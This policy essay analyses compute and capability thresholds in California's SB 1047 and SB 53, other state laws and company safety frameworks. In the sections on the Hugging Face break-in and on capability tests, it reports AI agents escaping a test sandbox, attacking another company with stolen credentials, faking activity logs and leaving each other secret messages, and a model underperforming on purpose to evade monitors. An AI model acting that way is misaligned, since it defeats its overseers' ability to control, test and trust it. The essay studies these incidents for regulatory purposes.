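SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

The cost condition was presumably meant to protect smaller companies, but it would have narrowed the law every year as chips improved. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, so $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26. If computing power per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the same sum would have bought about 2.8 × 10^26 by mid-2026. Cloud prices may be higher than their estimate of chip costs, which would lower both figures but not change the trend.

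Before training a model, a company above the threshold would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

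Newsom objected that size was the wrong test. In his message vetoing the earlier bill, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), he wrote that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. He also complained that the bill ignored whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

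These two objections support different laws. If small models can be dangerous, legislators should look for a better measure of capability, but if the danger depends on the setting, they should regulate uses, as Colorado does. The objection about settings seems weak against the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent, since a model that can help someone build a weapon can do so through an ordinary chat window. The objection about small models now looks stronger, if Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish is right that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. But that objection applies equally to the bill Newsom signed.

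### The working group's advice and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how to regulate frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which they published in June 2025, advises against using one threshold for every purpose. It cites the EU's AI Act as a more flexible approach, because the Commission can also designate models below the Act's compute threshold. The group also wanted a way to update the thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metric.

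SB 53 uses two metrics, and neither measures capability. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes operations the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. SB 1047 did not specify whether to add later training to the original run. Neither text mentions compute used to train a parent model for distillation.

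The second metric is revenue. Every company that trains a frontier model must publish basic information when it releases one, report critical safety incidents, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. Capability therefore affects what a company does under the law, but each company sets its own capability thresholds.

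| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations, including later training |
| Extra duties for large companies | No separate tier | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
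| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who may change the compute threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The Legislature, with advice from a state department |

The compute threshold is a proxy for danger, while the revenue threshold indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork. An Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold in July 2025 to avoid overburdening start-ups, and legislators raised it to $500 million in September. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold has only the basic duties. A company with billions in revenue has no duties for an equally capable model if it trained that model with 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the compute threshold.

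Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* notes that the law applies to only a handful of companies. Legislators chose this knowingly, writing in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that more legislation might be needed then.

The late amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. According to the committee's analysis, legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

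### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted laws with the same main parts, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), credits SB 53 with inspiring both laws. Some of its writers had worked on the 2025 California report, so they were partly describing the influence of their own ideas.

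New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and gave oversight to a new office within the state's financial regulator. With similar laws in all three states, a company can use much of the same framework and reporting procedure in each. But a mistake in the California text may recur wherever legislators copied it.

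### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of SB 53 came about six months after it took effect. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks, and had confined them to an environment whose only route to the internet was a service for fetching software. The models exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and other methods. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

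SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

Sources give different reasons why the law did not cover the incident. KQED reported that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. McCandlish has said that the state's own review attributed the gap to the law's reliance on a compute threshold.

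The statute lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

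The agents had escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody was reported hurt, which rules out the categories that require injury. The catastrophic-risk category doesn't apply either. The law's definition includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but only if they risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Nothing reported about the break-in suggests harm on that scale.

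The deception category is the closest fit because it does not require injury. Mission Local, drawing on METR's investigation, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring.

KQED describes the exclusion more broadly than the law does. The exclusion applies only to this category, and only if the evaluation was designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and had not asked the models to deceive the company or leave the test environment. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test invites models to get around controls, so some deception was part of what it was testing. But accepting that argument would let a company exclude almost any misbehaviour by describing its test broadly.

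The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law does not explain. The state could reasonably have decided that it did, because the agents had just attacked another company without human direction. It could also have decided that falsified logs and a contained break-in were too far from a disaster involving fifty deaths or a billion dollars. The case for requiring a report was therefore arguable under this part of the definition and weak under the rest.

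The duty to report also depends on a separate compute threshold. A company only has to report incidents involving its frontier models, so if every model in the break-in had taken less than 10^26 operations to train, OpenAI would have had no duty to report it even if someone had died. Outsiders cannot rule out that all the models were below the threshold, because leading companies usually keep their training compute secret.

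It helps to consider what would have happened if legislators had changed only one provision:

| Change to SB 53 | Would OpenAI have had to report the break-in? |
|---|---|
| Lower the compute threshold to 10^25 | Only if the deception category applied |
| Delete the evaluation exclusion | Only if the deception showed enough added risk and a model was above 10^26 |
| Require reports of any serious loss of control, with or without injury | Yes, if a model was above 10^26 |

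The break-in therefore fell outside the law mainly because the law defines an incident narrowly. The evaluation exclusion probably mattered less than press accounts suggest. The compute threshold may have been a second obstacle, but lowering it alone would not have brought the break-in under the law.

The recommendations from the state's November review mostly fit this explanation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting but no new compute threshold. It also lists baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the law less dependent on compute. McCandlish may have had that dependence in mind. A compute threshold could exclude a future incident involving an efficient model, but that doesn't show that the threshold is why this one went unreported.

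Legislators narrowed the definition deliberately. The Assembly committee's list of September 2025 amendments includes one that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result to Mission Local, saying SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Excluding minor faults is reasonable, since reports of them could overwhelm a state office, but the 2026 incident, in which AI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company, was not minor.

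Waiting for injury also conflicts with the purpose of SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* describes as a way to produce evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. Near misses are some of the most useful evidence because they reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. In this case, the public learned the details from OpenAI's disclosures and from investigators it chose to admit. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and that their inquiry covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May.

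Unlike the possible gap in the EU's AI Act, California's gap does not depend on whether a model is already on the market. SB 53 applies once a company starts training a frontier model, so it could have covered an unreleased model in an internal test. It also requires large companies to periodically send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Although the incident fell outside the reporting rule, other laws still applied to OpenAI, and the state attorney general sued the company over the attacks in November.

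### Would the vetoed bill have covered it?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill's text gives this view considerable support. An incident could qualify if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, or if technical controls failed critically. Both descriptions fit what happened, and the bill neither required an injury nor excluded evaluations.

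However, the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that an attack with limited damage revealed an existing risk without increasing it. Others could have replied that skilled hacking agents loose on the internet with stolen credentials did increase the risk, at least until somebody stopped them. The second argument seems more persuasive, particularly because a company had to report once it reasonably believed an incident had occurred.

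Wiener is probably right about the type of incident, but it is less clear that SB 1047 would have covered the models. It had the same compute threshold as SB 53, plus the $100 million cost condition, so it could have missed a model that SB 53 covers. His conclusion therefore also depends on how OpenAI trained the models and what the training cost.

A report within 72 hours would have informed the attorney general, but it would not have prevented the attack. SB 1047's other duties might have helped more. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the state could have begun work on mandatory audits and additional measures against loss of control. The duties to secure a model and be able to shut it down applied before training, so a company could not have avoided them by keeping the model in testing. But the duty to assess whether the model could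 cause critical harm did not apply while the company used it only for training or reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI might have reached this test without making that assessment.

Tara Gallegos, a spokesperson for Newsom's office, replied without addressing Wiener's reading of the bill. She said that critics were ignoring SB 53, which Wiener had also written, and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". After the break-in, OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

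### Who may change the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell early and easily that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria closely follow the working group's advice. The department may propose a trigger based on capability, but the Legislature would have to pass a new law to make this or any other change to the definitions.

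The annual review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the procedure that Gallegos mentioned could lead to a lower compute threshold without fixing the main cause of the gap. The Office of Emergency Services cannot widen the definition either. It can only let companies comply with a federal reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

Earlier versions of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power in September 2025, when they made the other concessions to opponents. Companies had some reason to dislike the power, because the official who could sue them would also decide whether the law applied to them. Training runs also take months to plan, and a sudden change could impose new duties halfway through. Limiting changes to a fixed date each year would have answered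 much of this complaint while keeping the power.

The legal think tank LawAI had warned about this while the working group's report was still a draft. It expected legislators to leave out updating mechanisms unless somebody championed them, and predicted policy failures as a result. LawAI also noted that a threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. A month after the break-in became public, the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) similarly argued for a flexible definition, warning against lines that are too broad or too narrow.

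SB 1047 would have given officials more power. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute threshold every year, with the approval of a nine-member board. But the $100 million condition could change only with inflation. If a company had used better algorithms to train a dangerous model for $5 million, the bill would not have covered it, however low the agency set the compute threshold.

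Even an official with full power to change a threshold may not use it. The European Commission, for example, has left the AI Act's compute threshold at 10^25. An annual deadline, which both California texts included, at least forces somebody to reconsider the threshold.

### The November 2026 recommendations

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. The order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the shutdown requirement (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The Government Operations Agency consulted four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services, and on 18 November the governor released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The report's proposals have no force until legislators adopt them.

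The change most relevant to the Hugging Face case is to incident reporting. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. The shorter deadline would not have helped in July, because OpenAI had no duty to report. The wider definition would matter much more, but whether it covers a loss of control without injury will depend on its wording.

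The report also proposes that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. Newsom's announcement says "all AI companies must follow" them, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. Covering every company would address his 2024 objection that small models may be dangerous too, and a company could not escape the standards by training efficiently.

However, "all AI companies" is itself a trigger, and one broad enough that it could include a five-person firm that builds invoice-sorting software. A baseline of a few security practices may do that firm little harm, but independent testing at every stage could cost more than the product is worth. The Legislature will probably need thresholds again to decide which companies owe which duties, and the proposals already contain one. CalMatters reports that only developers of "large AI systems" would have to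 show that they can shut their models down.

The shutdown proposal goes further than SB 1047. The vetoed bill required developers to be able to stop a model, but let them describe when they would do so. Under the new proposal, state officials could order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. This power is useful only while the company controls the model, because it cannot switch off published weights that other people have downloaded. SB 1047 limited its requirement to models and copies under the developer's control for the same reason.

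Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, and make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. A December bill would write such a cap into law, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). SB 53 uses a model's training compute as an indirect sign of what the model can do, whereas compute spent on automated research measures the activity the state wants to limit. The measure would still be imperfect, because better methods get more research out of the same chips. Officials would also have to distinguish AI that designs new models from AI that helps engineers with ordinary programming, and a company could classify much of its work either way.

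The proposals rely heavily on outside auditors, whom the state would license. The state might also assign auditors to companies, since auditors have reason to please a company that chose them. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies. Newsom had already signed two laws on auditing, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. In his September order, he told agencies to speed up both.

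Newsom will leave most of this to his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Becerra did not mention the compute threshold in that pledge, but the Department of Technology must make its first recommendation on it by 1 January.

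## Company safety frameworks: safeguards triggered by measured capability

California leaves large AI developers to set their own capability thresholds, and most use a method that Anthropic introduced in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such a policy.

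### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

These policies consist mainly of if-then rules. A company works out how somebody could use a model to cause a disaster, and which ability would make the model much more useful for doing so. It names that ability as a threshold and chooses tests for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards before going further. Some safeguards stop users from misusing the model, and others prevent theft of its weights.

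Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a weapons threshold, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Below the threshold, Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), training models to refuse dangerous requests and guarding the weights against opportunistic thieves. Above it, the company had to apply ASL-3, whose safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and sophisticated non-state attackers.

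Nobody can test this ability directly, because that would mean letting people build a weapon. The tests are therefore proxies, as a count of training operations is, but they measure something much closer to the danger. Anthropic's rule allowed for the tests' uncertainty. As the company explained when it announced its first use of ASL-3, the higher level applied if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. APHIS's old rule also treated engineered plants as risky until the developer showed otherwise, but the developer had to convince a government agency, while Anthropic made the determination itself.

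### How Anthropic decided on ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, Anthropic reported ten biological evaluations. The most direct was a trial of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, which gives an uplift of

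63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5.

The people using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, an uplift of 1.7.

Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 kept the risk acceptable and that one of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out the need for ASL-3. The groups were small, which supports that caution. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have meant an uplift of about 2.9.

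The trial could show that a model was acceptably weak, but the upper line was too high for it to show that a model was dangerous by Anthropic's own standard. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. Anthropic's alternative line, a raw uplift of 0.8, was probably unreachable too, since the two scores could differ by at most 0.75.

The other tests did not settle the matter. The table gives some of them. The virology task scores allow the model five attempts.

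| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line, like the previous model |
| Questions on biological weapons | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Better than experts on 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening by suppliers | A workable design that evades several screening methods | None |

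Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Anthropic thought human graders had scored those questions unreliably. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many users. Every participant in the uplift trial also made critical errors.

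Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections before determining whether the model needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. The company had started preparing the protections after its previous model, partly to have them ready and partly because it expected the first version to need improvement. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that monitor users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past the safeguards. To protect the model's weights from theft, it limited how fast data could leave its secure systems, since a thief would need to move a very large file.

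These safeguards imposed a fairly small burden, which made it easier for Anthropic to apply them to Opus 4 on weak evidence. The classifiers added moderate computing costs and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so if Anthropic was wrong about the model, some biologists lost a little time. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

It is less clear how well the tests measured the danger. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) raised this question about the whole industry a few weeks after the release. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a weak proxy for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill that people don't learn from text. But most of its competitors had less evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven leading developers, credits only Anthropic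 with a trial of this kind.

### OpenAI's two thresholds and Google DeepMind's early warnings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds for each danger the company tracks. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release.

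OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026, to a model called Astra. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. Like Anthropic, it tightened safeguards before it was sure. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

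After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and taken full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI released Astra two days later but gave only a small group access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

The threshold affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but it did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not classified any earlier model as Critical. The framework's requirement to control risks during development therefore did not apply to the models that escaped, even though they were capable enough to attack another company. A two-week pause in some training followed the incident rather than a test result. OpenAI has since promised to revise the framework, and in November its *Managing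 frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and release.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum capability a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. The April 2026 version added lower "tracked" levels for some risks and, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, raised the security standard for models that people could misuse. Testers check whether a model has reached an "alert threshold" somewhat below the critical level. If it has, the company investigates how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response.

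| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| When safeguards against misuse apply | Before release at High; during development too at Critical | Before release outside the company |
| Manipulation of people | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Has its own critical level |
| If a rival releases a similar model | OpenAI may consider releasing even a Critical model | The company may treat its own model as adding little risk |

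Google DeepMind's safeguards for models that can speed up AI research also cover high-risk uses inside the company, but not further development. OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger can apply earlier.

### Promises that gave way

Several of these policies became weaker as models approached the thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and said it would instead rely on measures such as terms of use that restrict political campaigning. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025), but now allowed the release of high-risk models with safeguards. It would also consider releasing a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

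Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, said that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety measures. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment, and Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and describes its safety goals as public targets, not hard commitments. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, kept this structure.

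The person who led the rewrite defends it in a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post correctly notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might abandon key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But this meant the company could withdraw its most demanding promise when keeping it might have been hardest, although it had kept its less demanding promise to apply ASL-3.

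The argument about competition is still serious, because if one company pauses and four others continue, people may be no safer. Google DeepMind writes that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. This is a reason for a law that binds every developer, since companies are poorly placed to bind one another.

### The Code of Practice and SB 53

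The EU and California have made parts of these frameworks binding. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to meet binding duties. A company that signs its chapter on safety and security agrees to write a framework, divide each major risk into tiers based on measurable capabilities, and explain what level of risk it will accept. The framework has to cover weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, so a signatory can't drop manipulation the way OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

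Under the Code, companies propose the tiers, and the AI Office can question whether they are adequate. The Code itself sets no test score at which a model becomes too dangerous. California has less say under SB 53. A large developer must follow the framework it publishes, so violating it is illegal, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons.

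Companies can also keep their own policies separate from the documents the law makes them follow. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in May OpenAI (2026) published a similar document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules. According to that document, it depends on the compute thresholds in law, while the Preparedness Framework does not. A model that reaches Critical after an unusually efficient training run might therefore fall under OpenAI's voluntary policy but not the legally binding one.

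### A public commission to set the threshold

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), proposed as California ballot measure 25-0034, would have taken the choice of threshold away from companies. A state commission would have defined the level of capability at which AI systems pose a material risk of serious harm. It would have considered mass unemployment, threats to democracy and concentration of power as well as physical danger and loss of human control. It could have used test scores, compute, the length of time a system can work alone, or any other objective metric. The proposal would have applied only to companies that did substantial AI research in California and met size tests.

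Until the commission had written its definition, a system would have met the threshold in any of three ways:

- by taking more than 10^26 operations to train;
- by passing at least three professional examinations, from a list that included law, medicine and accounting;
- by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human intervention.

The examinations are easy to understand and hard for a company to redefine, but they measure the ability to replace professionals much better than the ability to help with an attack. Other parts of the proposal would have quickly become outdated. For example, companies would have had to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and one interim sign of expansion was a 20% improvement on tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A model that already answers 90% of the questions correctly cannot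 improve by 20%.

The commission could have fixed such mistakes. It would have had to review the threshold every year, and within 90 days of evidence that it did not cover dangerous systems. In an emergency, four of its seven members could have started a review, and a revised threshold would have taken effect immediately, much faster than waiting for the Legislature to amend SB 53. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies, and noted that it could fine them up to 20% of their Californian revenue.

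As of December 2026, the proposal has not become law and California has no such commission. A commission would have removed the companies' conflict of interest, but it would have needed the same tests that left Anthropic unsure about Opus 4.

### Why capability tests are hard to rely on

Capability tests can trigger safeguards only after training has produced the ability they measure. OpenAI's rule for Critical models covers development, but the company did not learn that Astra might be Critical until the model already had the ability, so it chose any earlier safeguards without that knowledge. Testing partly trained versions shortens this delay but does not remove it.

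Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw an ability out. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but it scored 0.81 when testers counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic used the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. That seems fair for a novice working alone, but a group with a laboratory might be able to check some of the answers. Google DeepMind warns that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do, so it tries to test models with the tools and extra computing power that users could add.

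Tests also become less informative over time. By 2025, Anthropic's model before Opus 4 had beaten experts on the virology questions with images, so a high score from Opus 4 provided little new information. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra also did well on that version, and used two previously unknown flaws.

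Anthropic's models pass most of the quick biological tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that they are safe, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out whether the models are dangerous, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. If a rule applies safeguards unless tests rule out danger, every new model then gets them. The threshold no longer separates models, and the safeguards become a permanent requirement, which is tolerable when the safeguard is a classifier but not when it is a pause in training.

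A model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on matched coding tasks when the company framed the work as safety research, compared with about 16% when the company framed it as capabilities research. A test of dangerous abilities could likewise understate them if the model objects to the work.

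### Margins, outsiders and an early filter

One way to allow for hidden ability is to set the threshold for action below the score that indicates danger. Suppose a model is dangerous at a score of 80, and testers fear that it could hide a quarter of its ability. They should then act at 60, since a model that scores 60 might be capable of 80. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds also allow for progress between assessments, and the company may test more often if models improve faster than it expected. But nobody knows how much ability a model might hide, and a wider margin brings more harmless models under the safeguards.

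Outside testers address a different weakness, which is that the company has an interest in a low score. OpenAI planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra. Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, though the company said in February that its models did not yet require this. Outsiders can also try methods that the developer overlooked, but they need enough time and access, and they can't fix a test that no longer gives useful information.

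Compute can serve as a first filter before there is a model to test. Google DeepMind already uses a similar filter when it updates a model, looking at the new version's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks to help decide whether to repeat the full assessment. A small model with strong general scores can therefore still be considered for full assessment.

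## Rules that attach to the company: the entity-based proposal and the federal bills of 2026

A capability test can find a dangerous model only once the model exists, and a compute threshold has become a less reliable way to predict which models will be dangerous. In their July 2025 paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies at the frontier instead. A company that spends enough on advanced AI would have duties for all its work, regardless of which of its models turned out to be dangerous.

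### Why cover the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the chief task of frontier regulation, at least for now, is to help officials and the public find out which dangers are real. A law that applies only to models with dangerous properties depends on knowing this before anyone has investigated. It also discourages testing, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability takes on duties that a rival avoids by not testing. Legislators could make testing mandatory, but they would still need some other trigger to determine which developers must test.

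Compute avoids this problem but is hard to define. A law would have to say whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and whether every later use counts as training if a model keeps learning after release. A company might also use a covered model to discover a better design, then train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that legislators could settle such questions, but expect the answers to differ between states and to need frequent revision. They think a company's spending changes more slowly and is easier for generalist legislators to follow.

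Besides banking, they cite insurance, another industry where products change quickly and differ between firms. The banking precedent also shows how a size test can fail. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for the strictest federal bank rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was below the new threshold when it collapsed in 2023, and the government protected all its depositors because it feared the failure would spread.

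The sample trigger of $1 billion a year counts only spending on general-purpose models trained on extensive, diverse data, so a bank that spent as much on fraud detection would not qualify. Ball and Ramakrishnan also suggest variations. For example, a law could count only spending on compute, or it could cover any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and regulate that company's risky activities generally. The second version would keep some of the weaknesses of a compute threshold.

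### Internal models and working practices

Some of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe do not come from the features of any one model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and uses it to build powerful models. The developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal committee that was supposed to catch such problems. A rule about how companies handle covered models might not cover any of these.

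Other dangers come from combining models. Suppose a company has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Neither may be very dangerous alone, but an employee or an intruder could connect them. A company may also run hundreds of small models in parallel on one task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model just because each small model took less compute to train.

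An entity-based law would also apply before a model is released. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal evaluation, which raised difficult questions under the EU's AI Act about when a model is on the market. Those questions would not arise under a law that required a large developer to control and report on its internal testing as a whole.

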